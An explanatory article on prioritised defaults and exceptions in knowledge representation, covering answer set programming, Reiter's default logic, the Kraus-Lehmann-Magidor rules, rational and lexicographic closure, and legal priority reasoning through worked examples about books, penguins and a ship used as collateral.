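# Prioritised defaults and exceptions in knowledge representation for autonomous agents, and when numerical degrees of belief are not needed

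## What defaults, exceptions and priorities are

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how to write down what an agent knows so that a program can draw conclusions from it. Much of that knowledge is usually, but not always, true. *REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which describes a robot design that combines logical rules with probabilities, uses the example of a robot that has to fetch a robotics textbook and has no record of where it is. The robot works in a building with an office, a main library, an auxiliary library and a kitchen. From the rule that books are usually in the main library, it plans to go there, pick up the book and bring it back. If a thorough search finds nothing, it concludes that the book was never there and makes a new plan for the auxiliary library, the next usual place for textbooks. The robot chooses between rooms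 without probabilities and uses them only inside a room, where the camera may miss the book or a movement may fail.

The rule about the main library is a *default*, a rule that holds in typical cases and an agent may apply unless something it knows blocks it. Gelfond (2014), in *Representing Defaults*, recognises defaults in ordinary language by words such as "normally" and "typically", and adds that much of education seems to consist of learning defaults, their exceptions and how to reason with them.

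An *exception* is a case in which a default does not apply. The agent may know that the default's conclusion is false, for example that the book is not in the library because it is out on loan. Other facts only block the conclusion without showing it to be false. If a colleague has asked for the book, it may or may not have left the shelf.

A *priority* is an order that determines which of two conflicting defaults the agent applies. A book can be in only one place, so "textbooks are in the main library" and "textbooks are in the auxiliary library" conflict, and the robot's designer has ranked the main library default first. Other systems compute the order, for instance by preferring the default about the narrower class.

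### Why a rule without exceptions fails

Suppose the designer had instead written "all books are in the library". In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property Monotony, and reasoning that has it is *monotonic*. So "this book is in the library" still follows after the robot has searched the library and found nothing. The robot now holds both a statement and its denial, and in classical logic any statement follows from such a pair, including that the book is in the kitchen. Sridharan and colleagues make a practical version of this criticism of earlier robot systems, that when the logic doesn't allow retraction, one wrong commitment can lead to a failure from which the robot cannot recover.

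In a passage about laws of nature, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives two objections to writing every exception into a rule. The rule becomes extremely cumbersome, and the list is never complete, because there are exceptions nobody has met or can imagine. The rule that a book is in the library, for example, would need the conditions that it is not on loan, not at the bindery, not on somebody's desk, and so on.

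A further difficulty, which arises sooner, is that a rule with its exceptions written in as conditions applies only when the agent can establish every condition. A robot that has no information about loans cannot establish that the book is not on loan, so it concludes nothing, even though this is the situation in which it needs the rule. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found the same problem with actions in the 1960s. To plan a trip to the library, an agent has to presume that the trip will succeed if a few essential conditions hold, without first ruling out a jammed door, a flood and everything else that could stop it. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

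*Non-monotonic* reasoning gives up Monotony, so new information can remove an earlier conclusion. Philosophers usually call this defeasible reasoning. Aristotle already separated deduction from generalisations that hold "for the most part". In *Nonmonotonic Logic*, Straßer (2025) finds such reasoning in medical diagnosis, the interpretation of experiments and everyday life.

Each exception to a default is a separate rule, so adding one does not require editing the default. Gelfond and Kahl, in *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and the Design of Intelligent Agents*, call a program "elaboration tolerant" if a small change to its specification does not require changes throughout the rest of the program.

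### "Not p" and "p is false"

A default can apply in the absence of information because it uses *default negation*, written "not p", which means that there is no reason to believe p. By contrast, "¬p" means that p is known to be false, for example because someone has checked the records and the book is not on loan. A robot that has heard nothing about loans may therefore use "not on_loan" but not "¬on_loan".

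An example of McCarthy's shows what can go wrong when a programmer confuses default negation ("not") with classical negation ("¬"). A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is coming. If the rule reads "cross if not train", the bus may cross whenever it has no information about a train, for instance in thick fog. The safe rule is "cross if ¬train", which requires knowledge that the line is clear. In the textbook example, a wrong assumption only means a walk down the corridor, so default negation is good enough.

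Where an agent's information is complete, it can conclude that a statement p is false (¬p) if it has no reason to believe p (not p). For example, if an airline's timetable lists every flight, then a flight that is not in it does not exist. This rule is called the closed world assumption and is written ¬p ← not p, where the arrow means "if". Gelfond rightly treats it as another default, since the timetable may turn out to have a gap.

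### What a set of rules supports

Answer set programming (ASP) is a way of programming with rules of this kind. A program called a solver takes the rules and computes the sets of beliefs that they support. Here is a program of four rules for the textbook, with the comma for "and":

```
(1) book.
(2) in_main_library ← book, not blocked.
(3) blocked ← requested.
(4) go_to_main_library ← in_main_library.
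```

Rule 1 is a fact. Rule 2 is the default, and rule 3 describes an exception that blocks the default without determining where the book is.

An *answer set* is one coherent set of beliefs that a program supports, containing only what the rules force. *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle* (Shen and Eiter, 2025) gives the exact definition as a test on a candidate set S. The test first deletes every rule that has a condition "not x" where x is in S, then removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The resulting program, called the *reduct*, contains no default negation, so a single smallest set of statements satisfies it. If that set is S, then S is an answer set.

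One candidate is S = {book, in_main_library, go_to_main_library}. The only "not" condition in the program is "not blocked", and "blocked" is not in S, so no rule is removed. Deleting the condition turns rule 2 into "in_main_library ← book". Rule 1 then gives "book", the shortened rule 2 gives "in_main_library", and rule 4 gives "go_to_main_library". Rule 3 adds nothing, because no rule gives "requested". The smallest set that the rules produce is therefore S, so S passes the test.

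The candidate {book, blocked} fails, although it violates none of the four rules. Because the set contains "blocked", the test removes rule 2. The remaining rules yield only {book}, so nothing supports the belief that something blocks the default. Shen and Eiter trace the test to two principles of Gelfond's, that one should satisfy all the rules and believe nothing one is not forced to believe. Their smallest illustration is the program "p ← p". Both the empty set and {p} satisfy it, but the only ground for believing p would be p itself, so the empty set is the only answer set.

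Now add a fact:

```
(5) requested.
```

The old answer set no longer satisfies the program. The new one is {book, requested, blocked}. Rule 2 is unchanged, but the program no longer yields the conclusion that the book is in the main library or the plan to go there. The new set doesn't contain ¬in_main_library either. Lifschitz's *Two-Valued Logic Programs* describes an answer set as consistent but possibly incomplete, so a statement can be true, false or unknown. A loan would be the stronger kind of exception and would need the rule "¬in_main_library ← on_loan" as well as one that blocks the default.

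Programs can also have several answer sets, or none. In classical logic, "if not p then q" and "if not q then p" are equivalent. Written as the rules "q ← not p" and "p ← not q", they form a program with two answer sets, {q} and {p}, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. Two conflicting defaults behave the same way unless one has priority. The one-rule program "p ← not p" has no answer set.

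### Three readings of "usually"

"Books are usually in the main library" can mean three things. It can be a claim about *frequency*, which could be checked by counting the books. It can be a *rule* to assume that a book is in the main library until somebody reports otherwise. Or it can be a claim about what is *normal*, so that a book anywhere else needs an explanation.

If decorators emptied the main library for a month and the staff stacked most of the books in offices, the frequency claim would be false. The main library would still be where books belong, and there would be an explanation for each stack in an office. Whether the robot should keep assuming that a book is in the main library would depend instead on whether the staff had agreed to report every book they move.

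McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, uses a birdcage example to distinguish a rule about what to assume from a claim about how often it is true. If a customer orders a cage for his bird and the builder leaves off the top, the customer need not pay, even though he never said that the bird could fly. If the bird were a penguin, the customer would have to say so. This is a convention about who has to mention what, and it does not require that most birds fly. If most of the birds people talk about were flightless, the convention would make people say more than necessary, but it would not lead to error. McCarthy's example of a policy, which he takes from Jon Doyle, is that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise, and it involves no frequency.

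Normality is different from frequency, and neither guarantees the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, "books are usually paperbacks" is true but "books are paperbacks" is false. People also reject "humans are right-handed", though more than 90 per cent of humans are. The encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning says that "birds fly" would remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless. Some sentences of this form are not about normality. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" though about one tick in a hundred does, and a tick without the disease needs no explanation. That sentence probably works best as advice on what to assume after a bite.

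In *What Else Justification Could Be*, the philosopher Martin Smith bases a theory of justified belief on a similar contrast, between laws that hold other things being equal and brute statistical generalisations. He counts a situation as less normal when it requires more explanation. Any exact sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2^100, but it needs no more explanation than any other sequence, so it is normal despite being extremely improbable.

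Whether a default is read as a claim about frequency or about normality determines what its failure means. On the frequency reading, a missing book is just one of the minority. The robot of Sridharan and colleagues goes further and looks for an explanation, either that the book was never in the library or that somebody moved it. This treats the missing book as a breach of what is normal, although Sridharan and colleagues also call the auxiliary library the "second most likely location", which is the language of frequency.

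### Degrees of belief

The main alternative to ranking the rooms is to give each a number. A *degree of belief* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes a statement and that obeys the laws of probability. If a list includes every possible place and only one can be right, the degrees of belief for those places add up to 1. The *conditional probability* of A given B is the degree of belief in A supposing that B is true, defined as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). *Bayes' rule* follows from this definition and calculates P(A | B) from P(B | A): P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

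Suppose the probability that the textbook is in the main library is 0.58, with 0.30 for the auxiliary library, 0.10 for the office and 0.02 for the kitchen. These numbers are invented, and where an agent could get such numbers is disputed; the office trials below bear on that question. The robot searches the main library with a camera that misses a book one time in ten, and finds nothing. The chance of this result is 0.1 if the book is there and 1 if it is elsewhere, so its overall probability is 0.58 × 0.1 + 0.42 = 0.478. By Bayes' rule, the probability for the main library falls to 0.058 / 0.478, or about 0.12. The probabilities for the auxiliary library, office and kitchen rise to about 0.63, 0.21 and 0.04.

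Both methods now send the robot to the auxiliary library, and the order was enough for that decision. But the main library is still nearly three times as likely as the kitchen, so the robot should search it again before trying the kitchen, whereas a robot that has simply crossed the main library off its list will not. Sridharan and colleagues let the logical part of their robot treat a statement as certain once its probability passes a threshold, for example 0.9. The probability that the book is not in the main library is only 0.88, so the robot would have to look again before crossing it off.

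McCarthy had no objection to probabilities in principle: "That would be fine if we had the numbers". He added that probabilities normally require a list of all the possibilities in advance, whereas his axioms need no change when a new kind of case appears. With probabilities, if the building acquires a bindery, somebody has to reduce the belief assigned to the other four places. He conceded that his own method cannot weigh evidence and suits snap decisions, but he thought that many problems people describe as weighing evidence really call for snap decisions. Gelfond and Kahl do not treat the two approaches as rivals, and regard probability as commonsense reasoning about a rational agent's degrees of belief. For each case, from penguins to a household assistant, the practical question is whether the task needs only an order among the possibilities or also a measure of how far apart they are.

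## Penguins and cookbooks: exceptions to a general rule

Birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. An agent that knows this and hears that Tweety is a bird should conclude that Tweety flies, and should withdraw the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, point out that the agent need only give up its conclusion about Tweety and can keep its general beliefs about birds and penguins. It does not need probabilities for this, because it only has to decide which of the two rules about flying takes precedence. The example is so standard that researchers now also try it on language models.

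### Two extensions in Reiter's default logic

Raymond Reiter published default logic in 1980. A default in this logic has three parts:

```
bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)
```

The part before the colon is the *prerequisite*, which the agent must already have concluded. The part after the colon is the *justification*, which only has to be consistent with what the agent has concluded. The part after the slash is the *conclusion*. So the default means that an agent that has concluded that x is a bird may conclude that x flies, unless something it believes rules that out. Logicians call a default *normal* if its justification and conclusion are the same, as they are here.

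To find out what a set of defaults supports, the agent starts from the facts and applies defaults one at a time until no more apply. The result and all its logical consequences form an *extension* if the justification of every default used is still consistent with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes extensions as fixed points, since a default's conclusion must be consistent with everything the agent knows, including what it knows only through defaults. As with answer sets, there may be several extensions or none.

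Now let the facts be that Tweety is a penguin and that all penguins are birds, and let there be two normal defaults:

```
(D1) bird(x)    : flies(x)  / flies(x)
(D2) penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x)
```

The prerequisites of D1 and D2 both hold for Tweety. If the agent applies D1 first, it concludes that Tweety flies, which is inconsistent with the justification of D2, so D2 cannot be applied. If it applies D2 first, it concludes that Tweety does not fly, and D1 is blocked in the same way. So there are two extensions, and the logic does not rank one above the other. A sceptical agent, which accepts only what holds in every extension, concludes nothing about whether Tweety flies. A credulous agent, which accepts what holds in at least one, may conclude that Tweety, a penguin, flies.

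The second extension disappears if "penguins do not fly" is a strict rule, because the facts then contradict the justification of D1 from the start. That is a fair treatment of penguins, but it would not suit cookbooks, some of which do end up in the library. If both rules are to remain defaults, the designer has to make the general one yield:

```
(D1') bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)
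```

This justification is inconsistent with the facts about Tweety, so only D2 applies. It is still consistent for a bird of unknown species, so the agent concludes that the bird flies. D1' is a *semi-normal* default, meaning that its justification contains its conclusion and a further condition. Lehmann (1995) recounts in *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* that Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo needed such defaults because normal ones often gave unwanted results when there was more than one.

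The agent still does not have to establish that the bird is not a penguin, but the exception is now written into the default, so somebody has to edit D1' again to add ostriches and kiwis.

### Cookbooks in answer set programming

Sridharan (2021), in *Towards an Integrated Architecture for Transparent Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning*, describes a robot with the default that books are usually in the library, except for cookbooks, which are in the kitchen. In ASP, an *abnormality predicate* stops the default from applying to the exception. In the program below, ab(B) means that book B is abnormal with respect to the library default, where B stands for any book.

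```
(1) in_library(B)  ← book(B), not ab(B), not ¬in_library(B).
(2) book(B)        ← cookbook(B).
(3) ab(B)          ← cookbook(B).
(4) in_kitchen(B)  ← cookbook(B).
(5) ¬in_library(B) ← in_kitchen(B).
(6) book(atlas).
(7) cookbook(pasta).
```

The program has one answer set, in which the atlas is in the library and the pasta book is in the kitchen and not in the library.

Cookbooks are a *strong exception* because rules 4 and 5 lead to the opposite of the default conclusion. Without those rules, cookbooks would be a *weak exception*. Rule 3 would only block the default, as the colleague's request did for the textbook, and the robot would have to look or ask. Rule 3 is redundant for the strong exception, since the condition "not ¬in_library(B)" already stops rule 1 once the robot knows that the book is in the kitchen.

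Suppose the robot has to fetch a book it knows only by its shelf number, and has no idea whether it is a cookbook. Rule 3 does not fire, so the robot assumes that the book is in the library. A more careful designer would replace rule 3 with this one:

```
(3') ab(B) ← book(B), not ¬cookbook(B).
```

Rule 3' blocks the default unless the robot knows that the book is *not* a cookbook. The robot concludes nothing about the unidentified book, and it concludes nothing about the atlas until somebody adds the fact ¬cookbook(atlas). Gelfond and Kahl use the careful form in their textbook. If the library's catalogue marks every cookbook, the designer can add the closed world assumption for cookbooks, and rules 3 and 3' then give the same results. If the catalogue is incomplete, the choice between the rules depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with the school bus at the railway line.

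### Where the priority comes from

Rule 4, "Cookbooks are in the kitchen", is really a default as well. If we write it as one, remove rule 3, and state that a book in the library is not in the kitchen, the program again has two answer sets for the pasta book, one for each room. Restoring rule 3 leaves only the answer set with the book in the kitchen, so rule 3 is a hand-written priority.

Circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming as few abnormalities as possible, lets a user rank the abnormalities, but Kraus and colleagues complain that no standard procedure determines the ranking. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor (1992) make the same complaint about default logic, where getting the precedence right "needs the hand of an expert".

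An obvious procedure is to prefer the rule about the narrower class, a principle called *specificity*. All cookbooks are books but not all books are cookbooks, so the cookbook rule takes precedence. Specificity is easy to apply when one class strictly includes the other, but often neither does. University students are usually adults, adults usually have jobs, and students usually do not. Some students are under 18, so students are not strictly a subclass of adults, yet the rule about students should still take precedence. Specificity therefore has to be computed using defaults such as "students are usually adults", as well as strict inclusions. Lehmann calls the principle generally accepted but hard to formalise, because it is unclear what it means for a conclusion to be "based on" one rule and not another.

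### The Kraus-Lehmann-Magidor rules

Kraus and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They asked which patterns any sensible reasoning with "normally" should follow, whatever system carries it out. Their basic unit is the *conditional assertion* "if a, normally b", here a ⇒ b. Their central system has six rules:

- Reflexivity: a ⇒ a.
- Left Logical Equivalence: if a and b are logically equivalent and a ⇒ c, then b ⇒ c.
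- Right Weakening: if c ⇒ a and b follows logically from a, then c ⇒ b.
- And: if a ⇒ b and a ⇒ c, then a ⇒ (b and c).
- Or: if a ⇒ c and b ⇒ c, then (a or b) ⇒ c.
- Cautious Monotonicity: if a ⇒ b and a ⇒ c, then (a and b) ⇒ c.

Cautious Monotonicity replaces the Monotonicity of classical logic. New information can still overturn a conclusion, but not if the agent already expected that information. In the example Kraus and colleagues give, someone who expects rain tonight and expects the horse Fireball to win tomorrow should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain. The six rules also yield a converse principle called Cut: if a ⇒ b and (a and b) ⇒ c, then a ⇒ c. Both principles fail if "normally" means only that a conditional probability exceeds some threshold below 1, which matters in the lottery case below.

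David Makinson showed that Reiter's logic violates Cautious Monotonicity even when all the defaults are normal. Suppose that by default the book is in the library, and that by a second, rather odd default, a book that is in the library or the kitchen is not in the library. Without any facts, only the first default can be applied initially. In the only extension, the book is in the library, and therefore in the library or the kitchen. A colleague then tells the agent that the book is in the library or the kitchen, which the agent already believed. The second default can now be applied first, which produces a second extension in which the book is in the kitchen.

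Kraus and colleagues reject several inference patterns that are valid in classical logic. One is transitivity, which would lead from penguin ⇒ bird and bird ⇒ flies to penguin ⇒ flies. Another is contraposition, which would lead from a ⇒ b to ¬b ⇒ ¬a. They prove that adding either pattern to their rules brings back full Monotonicity.

The six rules already favour more specific defaults to some extent. From penguin ⇒ bird and penguin ⇒ ¬flies, Cautious Monotonicity gives (penguin and bird) ⇒ ¬flies, with no need for a stated priority. The rules provide no similar derivation of the opposite conclusion, (penguin and bird) ⇒ flies.

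The six rules can also be interpreted in terms of normality. Suppose all possible situations are ordered from more to less normal, and a ⇒ b holds if b is true in all the most normal situations in which a is true. The assertions that hold under any such ordering obey the rules, and every set of assertions that obeys the rules comes from some such ordering.

The six rules alone, however, are too weak to be very useful. They do not let an agent infer "green birds fly" from "birds fly", because some orderings make every green bird abnormal. Lehmann and Magidor therefore add Rational Monotonicity: if a ⇒ c, and it is *not* the case that a ⇒ ¬b, then (a and b) ⇒ c. The agent does not conclude that birds are normally not green, so it can conclude that green birds fly. This rule depends on what the agent does not conclude, and many sets of assertions can satisfy it. Lehmann and Magidor single out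 one, the *rational closure*, which treats every situation as being as normal as the defaults allow. Judea Pearl's *System Z* (1990) computes the same conclusions by sorting the defaults into levels.

### Four defaults, two levels

Here are four defaults about birds:

```
(1) bird    ⇒ flies
(2) bird    ⇒ wings
(3) penguin ⇒ bird
(4) penguin ⇒ ¬flies
```

The procedure temporarily treats all four defaults as strict rules and checks whether each one's "if" part is possible. A bird is possible, for example one that flies, has wings and is not a penguin. A penguin is not possible, because rules 3 and 1 imply that it flies and rule 4 implies that it does not. Defaults 1 and 2, which apply to birds, therefore go on level 0. The procedure then repeats the test with only defaults 3 and 4, which apply to penguins. A penguin that is a bird and does not fly satisfies both, so they form level 1 and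 the sorting ends.

To answer a question about penguins, the agent again starts with all four defaults as strict rules and repeatedly removes the lowest level until the remaining rules allow penguins to exist. Here it removes only level 0, which leaves defaults 3 and 4. These imply that a penguin is a bird and does not fly. The more specific rule overrides the general one, and the agent used only the defaults to reach this result. The four defaults also imply that black penguins do not fly, that green birds fly, and that birds are normally not penguins. They do not imply that a flightless bird is a penguin, which is correct because it could be an ostrich.

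For the books, given that a book cannot be in both rooms, the same procedure puts "books are in the library" on level 0 and both "cookbooks are books" and "cookbooks are in the kitchen" on level 1. The ASP program has the same priority, written by hand in rule 3.

The agent concludes neither that penguins have wings nor that they lack them, because the only default about wings is number 2, which it discarded with the rest of level 0. A penguin is abnormal in one respect, but the rational closure treats it as if nothing about normal birds applied to it. Researchers call this the drowning problem. The older methods do not have it. In Reiter's logic, both of Tweety's extensions would include wings. In ASP, a second default, for instance that books have barcodes, would have its own abnormality predicate and would still apply to cookbooks. However, the designer has to write the priorities in those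 systems, whereas the rational closure computes them.

### Getting the wings back

The cause of the problem is visible in the ordering of situations. Each row below describes a possible penguin.

| Penguin | Defaults it breaks | Highest level broken |
|---|---|---|
| A bird with wings that does not fly | 1 | 0 |
| A bird without wings that does not fly | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| A bird with wings that flies | 4 | 1 |
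| Not a bird, does not fly | 3 | 1 |

The rational closure compares situations only by the highest level at which they break a default, so the first two penguins tie as the most normal. Neither flies, so the agent concludes that penguins do not fly. It draws no conclusion about wings, because only one of the two has them.

The *lexicographic closure* breaks the tie by counting. According to *The lexicographic closure as a revision process*, Benferhat and colleagues (1993) and Lehmann (1995) proposed it independently. It keeps the levels but compares situations by how many defaults they break, first at the highest level, then at the next level down, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Neither of the non-flying penguins breaks a default at level 1. At level 0 the winged penguin breaks one and the wingless penguin breaks two, so the winged penguin is more normal and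 the agent concludes that penguins have wings.

The agent can also count the defaults it keeps, which is how *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019) explains the method. The agent looks for the set of defaults that is consistent with the facts and contains as many as possible from the highest level, then as many as possible from the next. For a penguin, that set is {2, 3, 4}, which leaves out only "birds fly".

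Lehmann and Magidor did not regard the missing wings as simply a mistake. They discuss a parallel case in which most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. The rational closure does not settle whether Jon is blond, and they defend this. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, somebody can add that as a new default. But if the system had already assumed that short Swedes are normally blond and only half of them were, nobody could retract the assumption by adding a default, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be false.

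Lehmann later traced the disagreement to two of the readings of "usually" described earlier, as a claim about what is normal and as a rule about what to assume. A penguin is not a normal bird, so the first reading gives no reason to expect it to have wings. The second does, because not flying is no evidence against wings. Lehmann considers the rational closure correct for the first reading and the lexicographic closure correct for the second, which he takes to be what Reiter intended. This seems right, and the second reading is usually more useful for an agent that has to act. A robot that knows a cookbook is in the kitchen should still expect it to have a barcode. But the second reading also leads the agent to expect Jon to be blond, without knowing whether height and hair colour are independent.

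Another weakness of the lexicographic closure, which Lehmann acknowledges, is that its results depend on how the defaults are written. If a single default, "birds fly and have wings", replaces defaults 1 and 2, penguins violate the whole default, and we again cannot conclude that they have wings. The rational closure gives the same answers for both versions. With the lexicographic closure, it is therefore better to write one property per default.

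### What the computations cost

Every step of System Z tests whether a set of strict rules makes something impossible. This is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic. No known method is fast in every case, although modern solvers handle very large examples. Lehmann and Magidor show that the rational closure of n defaults needs at most on the order of n² such tests, and fewer if the agent computes the levels once and stores them. The four bird defaults are all *Horn* rules, which draw at most one positive conclusion from a list of positive conditions. When every rule has this form, each test is fast and the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

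The lexicographic closure takes more computation, because the agent has to search among sets of defaults. Lehmann reports that the problem is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard and lies in the class Δ₂ᵖ, so a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver is enough. In Reiter's logic, deciding what holds in every extension is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe to be harder still. At least for the rational closure, computing the priorities need not take more work than writing them by hand.

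In *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming*, Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer (2026) compute the rational closure with an ASP solver. The user enters facts such as "defeasible(bird, flies)". The program guesses a level for each rule, rejects every guess that leads to a contradiction, and keeps the one with the lowest levels. A second program then finds the lowest level from which the condition in the query is possible. They prove that the results match those of the standard procedure. They also compared the speed of their program with that of InfOCF, an existing Python solver, on sets of 25 to 325 rules. On the largest set, their program took about 0.011 seconds and InfOCF about 0.12.

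The tenfold difference is probably partly due to the test itself. The ASP solver is compiled code and InfOCF is not, and every query was a rule already in the set. The program also accepts only rules with a single condition and a single conclusion, so it can handle the four bird defaults but not "rare cookbooks are in the vault".

Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2025), in *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, combine the two approaches differently. An ordinary ASP program produces the answer sets, and a separate list of weighted conditionals orders them from more to less typical. The user can then ask what holds in the typical cases, which helps when there are too many answer sets to read. In their example, being young counts 90 towards being a typical student and −50 towards being a typical employee, having classes counts 80 and −70, and having a boss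 counts −80 and 100. A person who is both a student and an employee, is young, and has classes but no boss scores 170 as a student and −120 as an employee. Another student and employee who has a boss, is not young and has no classes scores −80 and 100.

For "student and employee" the framework takes the lower of the two scores, so the second person, at −80, is the more typical working student. Alviano and colleagues prove that the conclusions obey the Kraus-Lehmann-Magidor rules. Somebody has to choose the weights, which are not probabilities, and the result can depend on that choice. If having a boss counted −130 for a student, the first person would be more typical.

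Other researchers have extended the rational closure to richer languages. Leisegang, Meyer and Varzinczak (2026), in *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic*, apply it to reasoning about points of view. For example, physicists typically treat the force of gravity as variable, and engineering typically adopts the views of physics, but engineers who build on Earth treat gravity as constant. They are an exception to the general rule, as penguins are to the rule that birds fly. For a large part of their language, Leisegang and colleagues translate both the rational and the lexicographic closure into the ordinary propositional case, with the same complexity bounds.

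The most directly practical result concerns ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes and relations in a field. DL-Lite is a family of ontology languages designed for large databases. A program can rewrite a question about a DL-Lite ontology as ordinary SQL database queries. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (Casini and Straccia, 2026) adds rules of the form "usually, an object in B is also in A" to two of these languages and shows that the rewriting still works. Answering such queries stays in AC⁰, a very low complexity class, when complexity is measured by the size of the database, with the rules and query fixed. A library with millions of records could therefore use defaults about its books with little extra computation. One of the two languages also allows several conditions in a rule, so it could express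 the rules about rare cookbooks. But under rational closure, the system would still not conclude that those cookbooks have barcodes.

*An ASP Translation for Non-Monotonic Reasoning on DL-Liteℛ with Prototype Descriptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2025) avoids that loss by limiting each exception to one individual and one rule, and by requiring the facts to justify it. In its example, dogs are trusted, wolves are not, and both have legs. Cerberus is a dog that the facts describe as not trusted, so he is an exception only to the rule about trust. Balto is both a dog and a wolf. Neither class is narrower than the other, so specificity cannot determine whether he is trusted, and the paper uses a typicality score instead. Because he is tame and lives in the woods, he scores about 0.4 as a dog and 0.3 as a wolf, so the rule about dogs takes priority and he is trusted.

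## A ship used as collateral: choosing between conflicting rules

Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group is a subset of the other, so specificity does not determine which default takes priority. Reiter's logic again gives two extensions, and they disagree about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty considers what an agent should conclude when its rules conflict. A bold agent picks one extension and reasons from it. Horty thinks this is sensible but hard to codify as a logic, since two agents with the same rules can end up with opposite beliefs. He calls credulous reasoning "crazy" when it leads an agent to believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not. The most popular answer is sceptical, or cautious, reasoning, which gives the agent no opinion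 about Nixon's pacifism because the extensions disagree.

Even a cautious agent can conclude too much. In Horty's example, a man's elderly parents have half a million dollars each. His brother reports that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister reports that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the man. Both siblings are normally reliable. The man inherits half a million in each extension, so a cautious agent concludes that he will inherit it and can safely put down a deposit on a yacht. But the reports conflict, so at least one sibling is wrong, and both may be.

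Researchers call this a floating conclusion, because it holds in every extension but for different reasons. Other floating conclusions seem harmless. If Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name, he is presumably either Dutch or Norwegian, and probably skates either way. Horty leaves open how to tell the harmless ones from the suspect ones. One difference is that each sibling's report is evidence that the other sibling is unreliable, whereas Rykkje's Norwegian name gives no reason to doubt that he was born in Holland.

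### Two laws and two principles

Lawyers cannot always leave a conflict unresolved. In *The Pleadings Game*, Gordon (1993) describes a dispute about an oil tanker. Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money to buy it, with the tanker as collateral for both loans, and Miller has repaid neither. Who gets paid first from the sale of the ship depends partly on whether Smith's claim on it is "perfected", which roughly means he has taken the steps needed to make it effective.

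The Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, allows a lender to perfect a claim on goods by taking possession of them. The federal Ship Mortgage Act, in Gordon's simplified version, allows a lender to perfect a claim on a ship only by filing a financing statement. Two traditional principles for resolving such conflicts give opposite answers here, so somebody has to rank them. *Lex posterior* gives priority to the newer law, which is the state code, and *lex superior* gives priority to the law with the higher authority, which is the federal act.

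Gordon's program enforces the rules of an exchange in which each party may concede, deny or argue against the other's claims. The parties can argue about priorities like anything else, so there is no fixed limit on how many levels of ranking they can dispute. In his example, Smith appeals to the newer law but admits an exception where the higher-law principle applies. Jones uses that exception, and Smith concedes the point. The exchange still ends in a draw, because the parties disagree about whether Smith has possession, whether he has filed, and whether two of the rules correctly represent the law. A court would have to decide those questions.

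### Deriving the priority

Brewka, in *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, simplifies the case by assuming that the lender has possession of the ship and has not filed. His program gives each default a name, so that other rules can refer to it. With slightly shortened wording, the defaults are:

```
UCC:       perfected  ⇐ possession
SMA:       ¬perfected ⇐ ship, ¬filed
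LP(a, b):  a ≺ b      ⇐ newer(a, b)
LS(a, b):  a ≺ b      ⇐ federal(a), state(b)
```

UCC is the state code, SMA the federal act, LP *lex posterior* and LS *lex superior*. "a ≺ b" means that rule a has priority over rule b. The double arrow marks a default that applies unless the opposite conclusion holds, so the first line is short for "perfected ← possession, not ¬perfected". The facts are that the lender has possession, the collateral is a ship, nobody has filed, the code is newer than the act, the act is federal and the code is state law.

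Brewka's procedure is cautious and works in rounds. It accepts a default only if no remaining rule could produce something that blocks it. It ignores any rule that has already been shown to have lower priority and that the default would block. With the program as it stands, the procedure derives nothing beyond the facts. UCC and SMA block each other, and so do LP and LS, because two rules cannot each have priority over the other.

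Now add one more fact, that the higher-law principle has priority over the newer-law principle in this case:

```
LS(SMA, UCC) ≺ LP(UCC, SMA)
```

1. In the first round, the procedure accepts the facts, including the new ranking.
2. In the second, it can ignore LP when it tests LS. It accepts LS and concludes SMA ≺ UCC.
3. In the third, it can ignore UCC when it tests SMA. It accepts SMA and concludes ¬perfected.
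4. The fourth round adds nothing, so the procedure stops.

The program derived the federal act's priority over the state code in the second round, rather than taking it as input. An agent that keeps a record of the rounds can therefore justify the priority as well as the verdict. The lender's claim is not perfected because the act requires a filing and there was none. The act has priority because it is federal law, and authority ranks above date, so it doesn't matter that the act is older.

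The record also shows what would change the verdict. If the lender had filed, SMA would not apply and nothing would block UCC, so the claim would be perfected without any change in priorities. The claim would also be perfected if a court ranked the newer law above the higher one, because the state code would then have priority.

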